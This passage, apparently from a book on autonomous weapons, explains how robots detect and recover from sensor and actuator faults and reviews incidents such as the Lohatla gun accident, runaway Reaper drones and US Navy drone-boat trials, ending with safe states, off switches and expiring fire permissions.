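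Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested a monitor on a simulated four-legged robot whose walking policy they left unchanged. The monitor estimates how much each sensor contributes to the policy's corrections to a stride, and flags corrections more than two standard deviations from those in healthy walking. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the highest level reached in fault-free calibration runs. In new 20-second runs, the monitor raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 with a faulty sensor and in none of the 64 without one. A simpler detector, which counted unusual sensor readings, never raised an alarm.

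Some of the 186 faults that raised no alarm may have been harmless, since the robot walked properly without help in 259 of the faulty runs. The monitor raised no false alarms in 64 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.7% per run, or about 80 false alarms in eight hours of walking. Every fault was present from the start of its run, so the test does not measure how quickly the monitor would detect a sensor that failed halfway through a patrol.

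### Faults that produce no alarm

Software can miss a slow drift if it keeps updating the measurements it expects. Updating is useful because measurements also shift when sunshine warms the camera mount or the hull settles on its springs. Suppose that after each check the depot robot moves the expected bearing of the gatepost 1% of the way towards the latest measurement. If the mount slips by 2° over eight hours, the bearing changes by about 0.00007° per check, and apart from noise the residual never exceeds 0.00007 / 0.01, or 0.007°. The camera is 2° out by the end of the watch, but the residual has never come near the threshold. A fixed reference, such as the bearing measured when engineers installed the camera, would catch the drift but would also set off an alarm whenever the mount warmed up.

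A fault that affects two sensors alike, such as the twisted mast described earlier, disappears when the software subtracts one reading from the other. If *x* is the true bearing of a target and the mast has turned by *b*, the residual is

(*x* + *b*) − (*x* + *b*) = 0

A third sensor on the same mast would agree with the other two, because the mast's movement would shift its readings in the same way. The gatepost check still works because the post did not move.

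Even a large residual is not enough to identify the broken part. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a wheeled robot whose surroundings caused its visual position tracking to register movement that had not happened. A robot with this problem would also calculate the wrong bearing for a gatepost. If the gatepost were 10 metres away, a 35-centimetre position error would give the same 2° residual as a twisted camera. A second landmark can distinguish the two causes. For a pylon 100 metres away in the same direction, a twisted camera would still give a 2° residual, but the position error would give only 0.2°.

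A frozen camera image is also hard to catch, because it starts out correct. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) compared frozen and black images in simulated robot arms controlled by π0.5, one of the models in the locked-joint tests, and by Nvidia's GR00T. When the wrist camera's image froze, the arm's commands in the first second pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds later, they had almost no relation to the correct direction. The frozen image also caused wilder movements than the black one. With GR00T, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen wrist image and 3.3% of runs with a black one.

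Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a physical arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the camera watching the scene gave a black image, and five when that camera's image froze. It never succeeded with either fault in the wrist camera. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it was not supposed to, which a count of completed tasks would not show. A programmer could detect an exact freeze by checking for identical images, since noise makes live images differ slightly, but only if they had thought of that fault in advance.

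### Switching to a spare

Once the software has identified a bad sensor, the simplest response is to use another. *KILVO* (2026) describes position-tracking software for humanoid robots that combines joint sensors, an inertial sensor, a camera and a lidar (laser scanner). When the researchers removed the joint sensor data, the software detected the gap and continued with the other three. When they removed the lidar data for ten seconds, it tracked the robot's position from the joint and inertial sensors but stopped mapping. Missing data are easy to detect, however. A lidar knocked out of alignment would be harder to detect because it would still supply data.

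A spare may also do only part of the original's job. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) reports position tracking that keeps working for up to a few minutes after every outward-looking sensor has failed. The depot robot could use similar tracking to find its way back to the workshop, but it would not detect anyone standing on the road. The legged robot in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) still crossed most terrain with one front camera disabled, but struggled to climb high obstacles.

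When there is no spare sensor, software can sometimes substitute a calculated value. After an alarm, Ziegler and colleagues' software replaced the suspect reading with the usual one for that point in the stride, or estimated the reading's error and subtracted it. With these corrections, the robot walked properly in 382 of 640 runs, up from 259. The corrections are possible because one stride is much like the next. The depot robot cannot replace a suspect image in the same way, because a usual image would not show whether a raider is on the road now.

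### Sharing the work among the remaining parts

An aircraft that has lost a control surface can often compensate with the remaining ones. In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored two flights in which a small jet-powered model of the F/A-18 fighter ejected part of its right wing. According to slides by an engineer at the company that made the controller (Gavrilets (2008), *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*), the aircraft lost 41% of the wing's area moment on one flight and 60% on the other, and landed itself both times.

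The company's press release, Rockwell Collins (2008), reported the larger figure as "almost 60 percent" of the wing. But area moment weights each piece of wing by its distance from the body, so the tip counts for more than the root. A rectangular wing loses 60% of its area moment when it loses only the outer 37% of its area. That is still severe damage, especially since the aircraft also lost its right aileron.

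Two pieces of software kept the aircraft flying. One restored control within about a second by changing the whole aircraft's angle to the airflow, so that the body and remaining wing produced the missing forces. The other compared the aircraft's response with that of a model of the undamaged aircraft, in effect using a residual, and strengthened the autopilot's corrections over about a minute. The standard deviation of the roll error fell from 4.1° to 2.4°. When the engineers briefly switched off the faster software, the aircraft banked to 90° and lost height.

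Two landings are a small sample, and these accounts come from the company. The aircraft did less well in the company's simulations, which included wind and turbulence. It survived every simulated landing with 20% damage but only 90% of them with 30% damage. Gavrilets does not define those percentages, so they may measure something other than area moment. FlightGlobal reported that by 2010 the model had also landed after losing parts of its tail along with 60% of the wing.

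A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has less to spare. Let *F*, *R*, *B* and *L* be the thrust of its front, right, back and left rotors. Neighbouring rotors turn in opposite directions so that their twisting effects cancel. To hover without tipping or spinning, the drone needs

*F* = *B*, *R* = *L* and *F* + *B* = *R* + *L*

If the front rotor stops, *F* is zero and *B* must be about zero too, or the drone will tip over. The left and right rotors then carry the whole weight, but nothing cancels their twist, so the drone spins. In flight tests reported in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), the software detected a stopped motor, sped up its two neighbours and reduced the opposite rotor to minimal thrust. The drone kept following a figure-of-eight path at 1 metre per second.

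Other recent work on this problem has been limited to simulation. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, a drone that starts on its path in a suitable orientation will stay on it after losing a rotor. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) presents a method for dividing the thrust according to which motor has weakened.

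A drone that follows its path while spinning may be able to land safely, but it is a poor platform for a gun. If it turned once a second, a fixed gun would turn 3.6° during a delay of a hundredth of a second between the firing command and the shot.

### Learning to move again

The methods above need a model of the damaged machine or a plan for each kind of damage. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, built a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate self-models that might explain the result. To best separate good models from bad ones, it then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and performed it. After 16 such movements, the robot used the best model to develop a gait in simulation.

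When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter and found a new way to move forward. Earlier methods needed far more physical trials. Bongard told Scientific American that a robot running so many trials might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff". But his robot's tilt sensors worked throughout. If one had been faulty, the robot could have fitted its self-model to false readings.

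Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did most of the work before the damage. They simulated millions of gaits for a six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 good ones of different types, each with its predicted speed. After damage, the robot tries the most promising gait, measures its speed and revises its predictions for similar gaits. Leaving out measurement noise, the revision after one trial is

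new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed)

Suppose the robot tries a gait that is predicted to reach 0.30 metres per second, but it manages only 0.05. A second gait is predicted to reach 0.28 and has a similarity of 0.8 to the failed one, so its prediction drops to 0.08. A third is predicted to reach 0.25 but has a similarity of only 0.1, so its prediction drops to 0.225, and the robot would try it next. One failure thus rules out many similar gaits. The actual method also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain.

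Cully and colleagues tested a walking robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. The robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. Its new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard gait on the damaged robot and 0.32 for the best gaits on the intact one. The robot measured its speed with its own depth camera, so a blow that broke a leg and damaged the camera could have led it to choose a slow gait that it measured as fast.

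*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) points out that the robot may also perform badly until it finds a good gait. An armed robot could spend a minute lurching about with a loaded gun during those first trials. The paper proposes starting with a gait that works tolerably under many kinds of damage.

More recent controllers learn mostly in simulation, where they practise with thousands of random faults. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained one for a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, heavier than most robots in such experiments. The controller infers that a joint has lost power from the last few readings of the robot's own movements, and often switches to walking on three legs. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs and crossed 13° slopes with a dead joint. The physical robot walked only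 on flat ground, and the researchers give no success rate for it. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers faults as severe as the failure of both hind legs, after which the robot drags its body.

### Why restored movement is not restored aim

A robot that stays on its feet may still be unable to do its job. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, measured the two separately with a four-legged robot that carried an arm on its back. One leg joint was weak, without power or locked, and the robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. Each cell gives the results of 20 physical trials:

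| Table height | Joint weakened: upright / placed | Joint without power: upright / placed | Joint locked: upright / placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

The robot stayed upright in 164 of the 180 trials but placed the object in only 139. Part of this gap is deliberate, because the controller estimates which joint has failed and limits how far the body may tilt. This helps prevent falls but sometimes keeps the robot from reaching far enough to place the object. The results in the last column are fairly strong, given that training had not included locked joints. Zhong and colleagues did not test two failed joints at once, or using the arm while walking. They also report no physical trials with an undamaged robot, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the damage.

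Shooting needs far more precision than placing an object on a table. An aiming error moves the point of impact sideways by

displacement = range × tan(error)

| Undetected error | At 100 m | At 300 m | At 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.17 m | 0.5 m | 1.7 m |
| 0.5° | 0.9 m | 2.6 m | 8.7 m |
| 1° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m | 17 m |
| 2° | 3.5 m | 10.5 m | 35 m |

A person is about half a metre wide, so a shot aimed at the middle of the chest misses if it lands more than 25 centimetres to one side. The aim can therefore be off by at most 0.14° at 100 metres and 0.014° at 1,000 metres. The gatepost monitor, with its threshold of 1°, almost never detected a 0.5° twist, so it would be far too coarse for certifying the gun's aim.

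Tests of walking allow larger errors. Ziegler and colleagues counted a run as successful if the average speed in each direction was within 0.125 metres per second of the command. A robot that walked forward at 0.5 metres per second while drifting sideways at 0.125 would have passed, even though it was moving 14° off course. That standard is reasonable for walking, since a robot can correct its course as it goes, but not for shooting, since a bullet can't change course after it is fired.

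The software can correct an aiming error only if it can measure it. If a limp tilts the hull by 3° and the tilt sensor works, the turret can compensate fully. But if the fall that broke the leg also bent the bracket between the camera and the gun by 1°, the new gait won't correct that error. The robot also can't relearn to aim the way it relearns to walk, because a failed attempt could hit the wrong target. Cully and colleagues' method taught a damaged arm to reach within 5 centimetres of a bin, usually in fewer than ten attempts, but a failed attempt there only put the hand in the wrong place.

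Damage can make a robot worse at recognizing things even when its camera is intact. A robot that drags its hind legs looks up at people from an unfamiliar angle, and in Fei and colleagues' tests, many of the models succeeded much less often when the camera was moved. None of these experiments on adaptation measured whether a damaged robot could still distinguish a rifle from a shovel, or hit what it aimed at.

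### Whether to disarm first

The military argument for continuing to operate a damaged machine is that other people depend on it. Don Hazelwood, who managed the US Army's unmanned aircraft, welcomed the DARPA flights because the effect of losing an aircraft's services is "much greater than the mere cost of the aircraft" (quoted in DefenceTalk). The safety argument is that an aircraft that can't fly with damage will fall on whatever is below it.

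Both are good arguments for continuing to fly, but neither requires the aircraft to keep its weapons ready. A damaged drone can land with its weapons locked, and the depot robot can return to the workshop or keep watching the road with its gun disabled. The choice is harder when people are relying on the gun itself.

If a robot disarms whenever its monitor raises an alarm, false alarms will sometimes disarm it when nothing is wrong. Suppose the depot robot's camera is twisted in 1 watch out of 100, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those watches and in 2% of the others. In 10,000 watches there will be 95 real alarms and 198 false ones, so only about one alarm in three will be real. The robot would be disarmed about twice as often with a sound camera as with a twisted one. Raiders who learned of the rule could also disarm the robot by moving the gatepost to set off a false alarm just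 before they attacked.

If an alarm sounds during an attack, the earlier method of weighing a mistaken shot against a missed attacker still applies. With a 32% chance that the camera is twisted and the shot will hit a bystander, firing does more good than harm on average if a well-aimed shot would prevent more than about half as much harm as hitting the bystander would cause. If thirty people are asleep in the depot, this favours keeping the gun ready. But the calculation assumes that the figure on the road is an attacker, and the evidence for that comes from the camera that may be faulty. If the lens is cracked, the figure may be a road worker. The case for staying armed is therefore much stronger for a ship's gun whose separate, working radar confirms an incoming missile than for a robot that identifies people with one damaged camera.

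Most alarms will not come during an attack, so disarming the depot robot for ten minutes while a soldier inspects the camera usually adds little risk, as long as a soldier is available. A sensible default for such a robot is to disable the gun when an alarm occurs, keep the wheels and cameras running, and let the soldier decide when to rearm it. Before rearming it, the soldier would need to check the aim against marks at known distances and test the recognition software on known objects.

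That default depends on the alarm reaching someone. Soldiers watching from the depot would notice a robot that fell over, but one that finds a new gait within a minute may look undamaged to them. If the software compensates for a broken leg without reporting it, nobody will have a reason to check whether the same blow bent the gun.

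## What damaged or disconnected weapons have done

A fault that nobody notices can keep doing harm for as long as the weapon operates. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, accounts for this with a measure of risk called *damage potential*, the harm that a failed system could do before a person could correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on its destructiveness, types of target, speed of attack, ammunition supply and range, and on how long people need to stop it.

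Scharre gives no formula, but a rough version would count the attacks that a failed weapon could make:

attacks = the smallest of *r* × *t*, *m* and *n*

Here *r* is the number of attacks per minute, *t* is the number of minutes until somebody stops the weapon, *m* is the number of attacks its ammunition allows, and *n* is the number of possible targets within reach. Suppose the depot robot's recogniser starts labelling everyone as a raider while the robot is parked beside a market with 100 people in it. The robot attacks one person every 5 seconds and has ammunition for 40 attacks. If a soldier switches it off after half a minute, it will have made 6 attacks. If nobody can switch it off, it will make 40. On a road with two people in range, it could attack at most two people, however long the soldier took to switch it off.

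If an operator has to approve each attack, the weapon stops after every one and waits for approval. Scharre accepts that the operator may not notice a failure until the first wrong attack, but the operator can then refuse the second. An operator who can only interrupt the weapon may be too slow. Scharre compares that operator to an inattentive passenger who is given the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense, fast traffic, and calls this "merely the illusion of control".

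Scharre would also add up the damage that all weapons of the same type could do, because identical software is likely to have identical flaws. His example is eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The F-22s had pilots. Most of the machines in the incidents below also had less autonomy than the weapons he had in mind, and one was a gun that soldiers aimed by hand.

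### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla. Some early reports put the number of wounded at 14 and described the gun as a robot.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007) is the government's account of the accident, which Lekota gave to parliament as defence minister. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets up to 2 kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and pointed along the row. One barrel fired a burst that hit the next gun and killed or wounded soldiers at the guns beyond it.

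The crews were using the guns in manual mode, in which they aim at the target and clamp the barrels in place. The guns also have an electric mode, in which the barrels move and a computer keeps them within set boundaries. By Lekota's account, then, the gun was not operating as an autonomous weapon.

The idea that the gun was a robot seems to come partly from a misreading. The South African technology site ITWeb interviewed Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s. He had heard that the South Africans automated the gun in an old upgrade, even though its manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that it was not designed for fully automatic control. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) presented this as a claim that the gun had been under fully automatic control during the accident. Lin and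 colleagues still called it a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" in December 2008, and gave the early figure of 14 wounded.

By then investigators had published a different explanation. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that an army board of inquiry blamed a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and a selector lever for its manual drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the police investigation also found a mechanical cause.

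Within a week of the accident, Jim O'Halloran of the reference publisher Jane's had suggested a mechanical cause. He thought a jammed shell might have set off other ammunition and spun the turret, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). The board gave a different explanation, but neither explanation requires a software fault. A broken connection explains why the gun was free to turn, but not what turned it. Recoil is one possibility, since only one barrel was firing and each barrel sits to one side of the mount.

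The accounts also disagree about the burst:

| Account | Shots | Duration | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-day newspaper report | Hundreds | Not given | Not given |
| Lekota's published statement | 15 to 20 | Under a second | More than 15 a second |
| Newspaper report of his statement | 15 to 20 | One-eighth of a second | 120 to 160 a second |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 4 a second |

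The first row comes from *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), which reported that the gun emptied two 250-round magazines. Lekota said that each magazine held 137 rounds. The third row comes from *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007). A gun of this type normally fires about nine shots a second from each barrel, so it could not have fired 15 in an eighth of a second. At the normal rate, Lekota's 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds, which matches the duration Engelbrecht gave.

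It is also unclear what stopped the gun. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) reports that it ran out of ammunition, which is possible after 20 shots only if the magazine was already nearly empty. Alternatively, the crew may have stopped firing. Either way, two seconds was too short for anyone to recognise the failure and intervene. The crew of the submarine Tang had about 20 seconds to escape its own circling torpedo, and that was also too short.

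A sheared pin usually gave no sign of trouble. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns without one. If the army's ten guns with sheared pins were spread at random among the 48, there was an 87% chance that those eight included at least one. A successful firing exercise was therefore weak evidence that the pins were sound.

Young disputed the finding that nobody had been negligent. He thought the gun had no end-stops, which are parts that prevent it from turning beyond a set arc. He said end-stops would also have disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems. In the formula, an end-stop reduces *n* by keeping the other crews out of the gun's reach. It would have worked even if nobody reacted and the gun did not detect the broken connection. Young had also seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in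 the 1990s. Testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it from swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down.

### Drones that flew on without control

On 13 September 2009, a crew in the United States lost control of an armed American MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan. The aircraft was remotely piloted, and its crew decided when it fired. After they lost control, it kept flying towards the border with Tajikistan.

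After the crew repeatedly tried to regain control, an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. At the last minute, the crew regained control and steered the aircraft into a mountainside. This account comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which summarises a New York Times report based on Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks.

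The official statement on the day of the crash, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), gave less detail. It said that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring the Reaper down and that there were no reports of civilian injuries, but it did not mention that the Reaper's crew had regained control. The Air Force did not explain why the crew had lost control. A spokesman declined to speculate, according to Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* promised an investigation.

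Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Reaper tried to fire. Its damage potential was therefore zero by the rough formula, but it could still have crashed into a town or crossed a border with live weapons. Scharre's fuller measure would include such harm because it counts any damage a system can do before people correct it.

The Air Force lost two smaller Predator drones in similar circumstances earlier that year. One was carrying a Hellfire missile when it lost contact with its ground station on 20 April, did not return to base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The other lost its return link, which sends data from the aircraft to the crew, on 13 May. Nobody had found the wreckage more than four months later, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

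Even with a working link, a crew can lose control of an aircraft that is too damaged to carry out commands. According to a U.S. Air Force summary, a Reaper's starter-generator failed about 80 minutes into a flight in November 2015, and the crew handed control to a team nearby. The aircraft immediately stalled. The nearby team handed control back, but all three flight control assemblies had failed, and the Reaper crashed. A U.S. Air Force investigation describes another accident, in which lightning struck or nearly struck a Reaper. The aircraft stopped responding to its pilot and turned sharply downwards to the left. It kept sending warning messages for about four minutes, so the crew knew it was badly damaged but could do nothing.

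Some drones need no link because they follow a preset course. The Tu-141, a Soviet-built reconnaissance drone that normally lands by parachute, works this way and so closely resembles the guided robot. On 10 March 2022, one crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, Croatia, damaging parked cars but hurting nobody. It probably flew until it ran out of fuel, though nobody has publicly established why it left its intended course. Croatian officials said they had found parts of an aerial bomb in the wreckage. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching the drone.

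In October 2024, a Russian aircraft shot down a Russian S-70, a large jet-powered combat drone, over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka. Observers generally believe the drone's operators had lost control of it and the pilot destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Ukrainian forces still recovered the wreckage, including the remains of a glide bomb. Russia is developing the S-70 to fly partly on its own alongside crewed fighters, but it is not known how much of this flight the software controlled.

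The crews of the Reaper and probably the S-70 needed help from another aircraft, which had to reach the drone before it landed or crossed a border. Shooting down a drone can also endanger people on the ground. The Reaper hit a remote mountainside, but it might have fallen on a village if it had been shot down over one.

### The American drone-boat trials

In 2025 the US Navy tested boats that could steer themselves and coordinate in groups, and several trials went wrong in different ways. The boats were not choosing targets, and the programme's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat.

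In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this account from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Holliday and colleagues (2025).

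The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the Navy and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The software may have been designed to idle the boats when it received inputs it could not accept. If so, the design worked on each boat but created a new problem for the fleet by leaving many boats drifting at once. Scharre's total for a whole type of weapon is meant to cover shared failures of this kind.

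The second problem occurred on 23 June, when a drone boat's engine started while a support boat was towing it out of a harbour in California. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it.

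Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an excerpt from a book by Katrina Manson, describes an accident with a drone boat that was still tied to its support boat. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomy mode, which required it to stay at least 80 metres from every other object. The rope was probably shorter than that, in which case the drone could not keep the required distance. The drone sped up and slowed down, crossed back and forth in front of the support boat, and capsized it.

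The rule was reasonable for a boat on open water. The boat may have had no way to represent a rope in its world model, in which case each attempt to move away would have pulled the support boat along. This can happen without any component failing if the software starts in a situation that its programmers had relied on the operators to prevent.

The captain of the support boat had no way to take control. After the capsizing, the drone turned and sped towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out of the water. This took about three minutes. The programme later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently.

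Drone boats of this model can exceed 40 knots, carry 1,000 pounds and serve as self-guided munitions, according to SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms*. At 40 knots, an untethered boat would travel about 3.7 kilometres in three minutes. It could reach many other vessels in a harbour before anyone regained control, and if it carried explosives, a single collision could sink one.

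In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans described the collision for Reuters, which had obtained videos of it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the second boat approached at high speed.

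A person with direct knowledge of both accidents told Jeans that they resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. This is compatible with Manson's account of a mistaken message in the June accident, but it does not establish whether, in the collision, the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it too late or did not respond. The Navy and both boatmakers declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

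A boat in traffic can stop safely only if other vessels can avoid it. A crewed ship might notice a stalled boat and steer around it, but other drone boats on the same mission might all head for the place where it stalled, especially if their software treats its last reported speed as current.

### Which failures become public

These incidents became public because somebody died, wreckage landed in another country, or a journalist obtained documents or a video. In the Reaper case, the public learned about the missile and the restored link only from leaked documents. The known cases therefore can't show what proportion of failures cause serious harm. Suppose armed drones go out of control 100 times, and five of these incidents kill people. If all five become public but only ten of the other 95 do, a third of the known cases will involve deaths, when the true proportion is one in twenty.

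Secrecy can also hide the deadliest cases. A weapon that misidentifies its target may record the attack as lawful, and the explosion may destroy the camera that would have revealed the fault. Even after months of public attention, it is still not known why the Zaporizhzhia drone missed its target. A drone that loses its link and flies across a border is much easier to recognise as a failure than one that strikes the wrong target.

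The number of successful operations is usually missing too. When Reuters documented failures in Anduril's drone tests, the company called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. It said that its Altius drone had flown for more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed, so the failure rate is unknown. Even a known rate would not show how often a failed drone landed safely and how often it flew towards people.

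Companies can also reasonably argue that a failed test doesn't always mean a product is dangerous. Anduril's spokesperson said that the company deliberately pushes its systems to their limits. Engineers would learn little about those limits from a test that never produced a failure. But failures can still be useful evidence of how a weapon behaves after a fault, though companies would have to publish what each machine did and how long people took to regain control, as well as how often it failed.

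Some reported incidents may not have happened. In April 2008, early reports claimed that SWORDS robots in Iraq, small tracked vehicles with machine guns, had turned their guns on friendly soldiers without a command. Lin and colleagues note that later reports denied this but confirmed that the robots had malfunctioned during development and testing. A soldier controlled the firing remotely, so even an unwanted movement of the gun would not have been an autonomous attack.

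The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are still the clearest fatal cases of a weapon selecting the wrong target by itself, although people disagree about how much the crews decided, and neither shootdown involved damage to the Patriot system. None of the public cases described here establishes that a damaged sensor led an autonomous weapon to select and attack the wrong person. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because an army could easily record such a death as a mistaken identification or a lawful attack.

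## Making a failed weapon harmless and what the rules require

A *safe state* is a condition in which a failed machine can do no further harm. A factory arm reaches one when a cut-out stops its motors. A weapon has several possible safe states, but each depends on parts that may have failed too, and most can endanger someone.

| Safe state | What must still work | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|
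| Hold fire | The software that controls the trigger, and the wiring between them | People the weapon was protecting |
| Stop | Brakes, or a switch that cuts the motors | Traffic that runs into it, and anyone who approaches a loaded weapon |
| Return to base | Motors, steering, power and position tracking | People along the route and at the base |
| Land | Flight controls, and some way to find clear ground | People below |
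| Disarm | A mechanism that blocks or disconnects the weapon | People the weapon was protecting |
| Self-destruct | A trigger and an explosive charge | Anyone nearby, including rescuers |

Holding fire is the simplest response, because the software only has to withhold the firing command. But a short circuit in the firing wire could fire the gun anyway, and a silent fault wouldn't trigger the software to hold fire. Stopping the machine can create a new hazard, as it did when 30 boats idled in the American drone-boat trials. Stopping also leaves the depot robot's gun and ammunition on the road, where raiders could take them.

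Returning to base needs the most. Suppose a blow leaves the depot robot's motors, steering, battery and position tracking each with a 95% chance of still working. If those chances are independent, the robot gets home with a probability of

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

A separate disarming mechanism with the same reliability would work 95% of the time. The robot should therefore disarm before it starts back, so that it is usually unarmed if it fails to return. Only about 1 robot in 100 (0.05 × 0.19) would end up armed and lost. The real figure would probably be higher, because a blow that breaks one part often breaks others.

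A drone that lands under power has to control its height and tilt and find a place without people. A parachute works without flight controls, but the drone drifts with the wind. Self-destruction prevents the enemy from capturing the weapon and can stop a drone before it crosses a border. But the fault may also have corrupted the drone's position data, so it could blow itself up over a school when the data places it over a field.

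The design of a disarming mechanism matters as much as its reliability. Suppose a motor has to push a steel block into the gun to stop it from firing. If the motor's cable breaks, the gun stays armed. Now suppose a spring pushes the block in, and an electromagnet holds it back only while the robot passes its own checks. If the electromagnet's cable breaks, the spring disarms the gun. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It can still fail if the spring rusts and jams, or if the robot has a fault that its checks miss, because the electromagnet then keeps holding the block back.

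### Why an off switch fails with the link

An operator who sees a weapon malfunctioning might try to switch it off by radio. This works only if the operator notices the failure in time, the signal arrives, and the receiver and disarming mechanism function. If the link is lost, the operator cannot stop the weapon or find out what it is doing.

Some weapons, like the drones launched towards Zaporizhzhia, have no receiver. Armies have good reasons not to include one. Hindustan Times reports that both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone without a control link also does not reveal its operator's location.

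An enemy could also exploit the switch. Anyone who imitated the stop command could disarm the weapon, or a whole fleet if every weapon accepted the same command. Checking that a command is genuine makes imitation harder but doesn't help against jamming, which blocks genuine commands too. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board named communication links and cyber threats among the main external weaknesses of unmanned systems. An ICRC online casebook reprints this finding beside Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a UN report on autonomous weapons.

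An alternative is a permission that expires. The gun works only while the operator keeps renewing the permission, so a lost link disarms it without any signal. How long the permission should last depends on how fast the weapon can do harm. In the earlier market example, the depot robot attacked 12 people a minute and had ammunition for 40 attacks. If its link failed, a 30-second permission would limit it to about 6 more attacks. A ten-minute permission would not limit it, because the ammunition would run out first.

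If a robot's permission to fire expires after 30 seconds unless the operator renews it, attackers could disarm the robot by jamming its link for that long. A robot that stayed armed without a link would be out of the operator's control during the same jamming. Neither rule is safe everywhere, but expiring permissions suit a robot beside a market better than a ship's gun with missiles approaching.

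### The 1907 rules for torpedoes and naval mines

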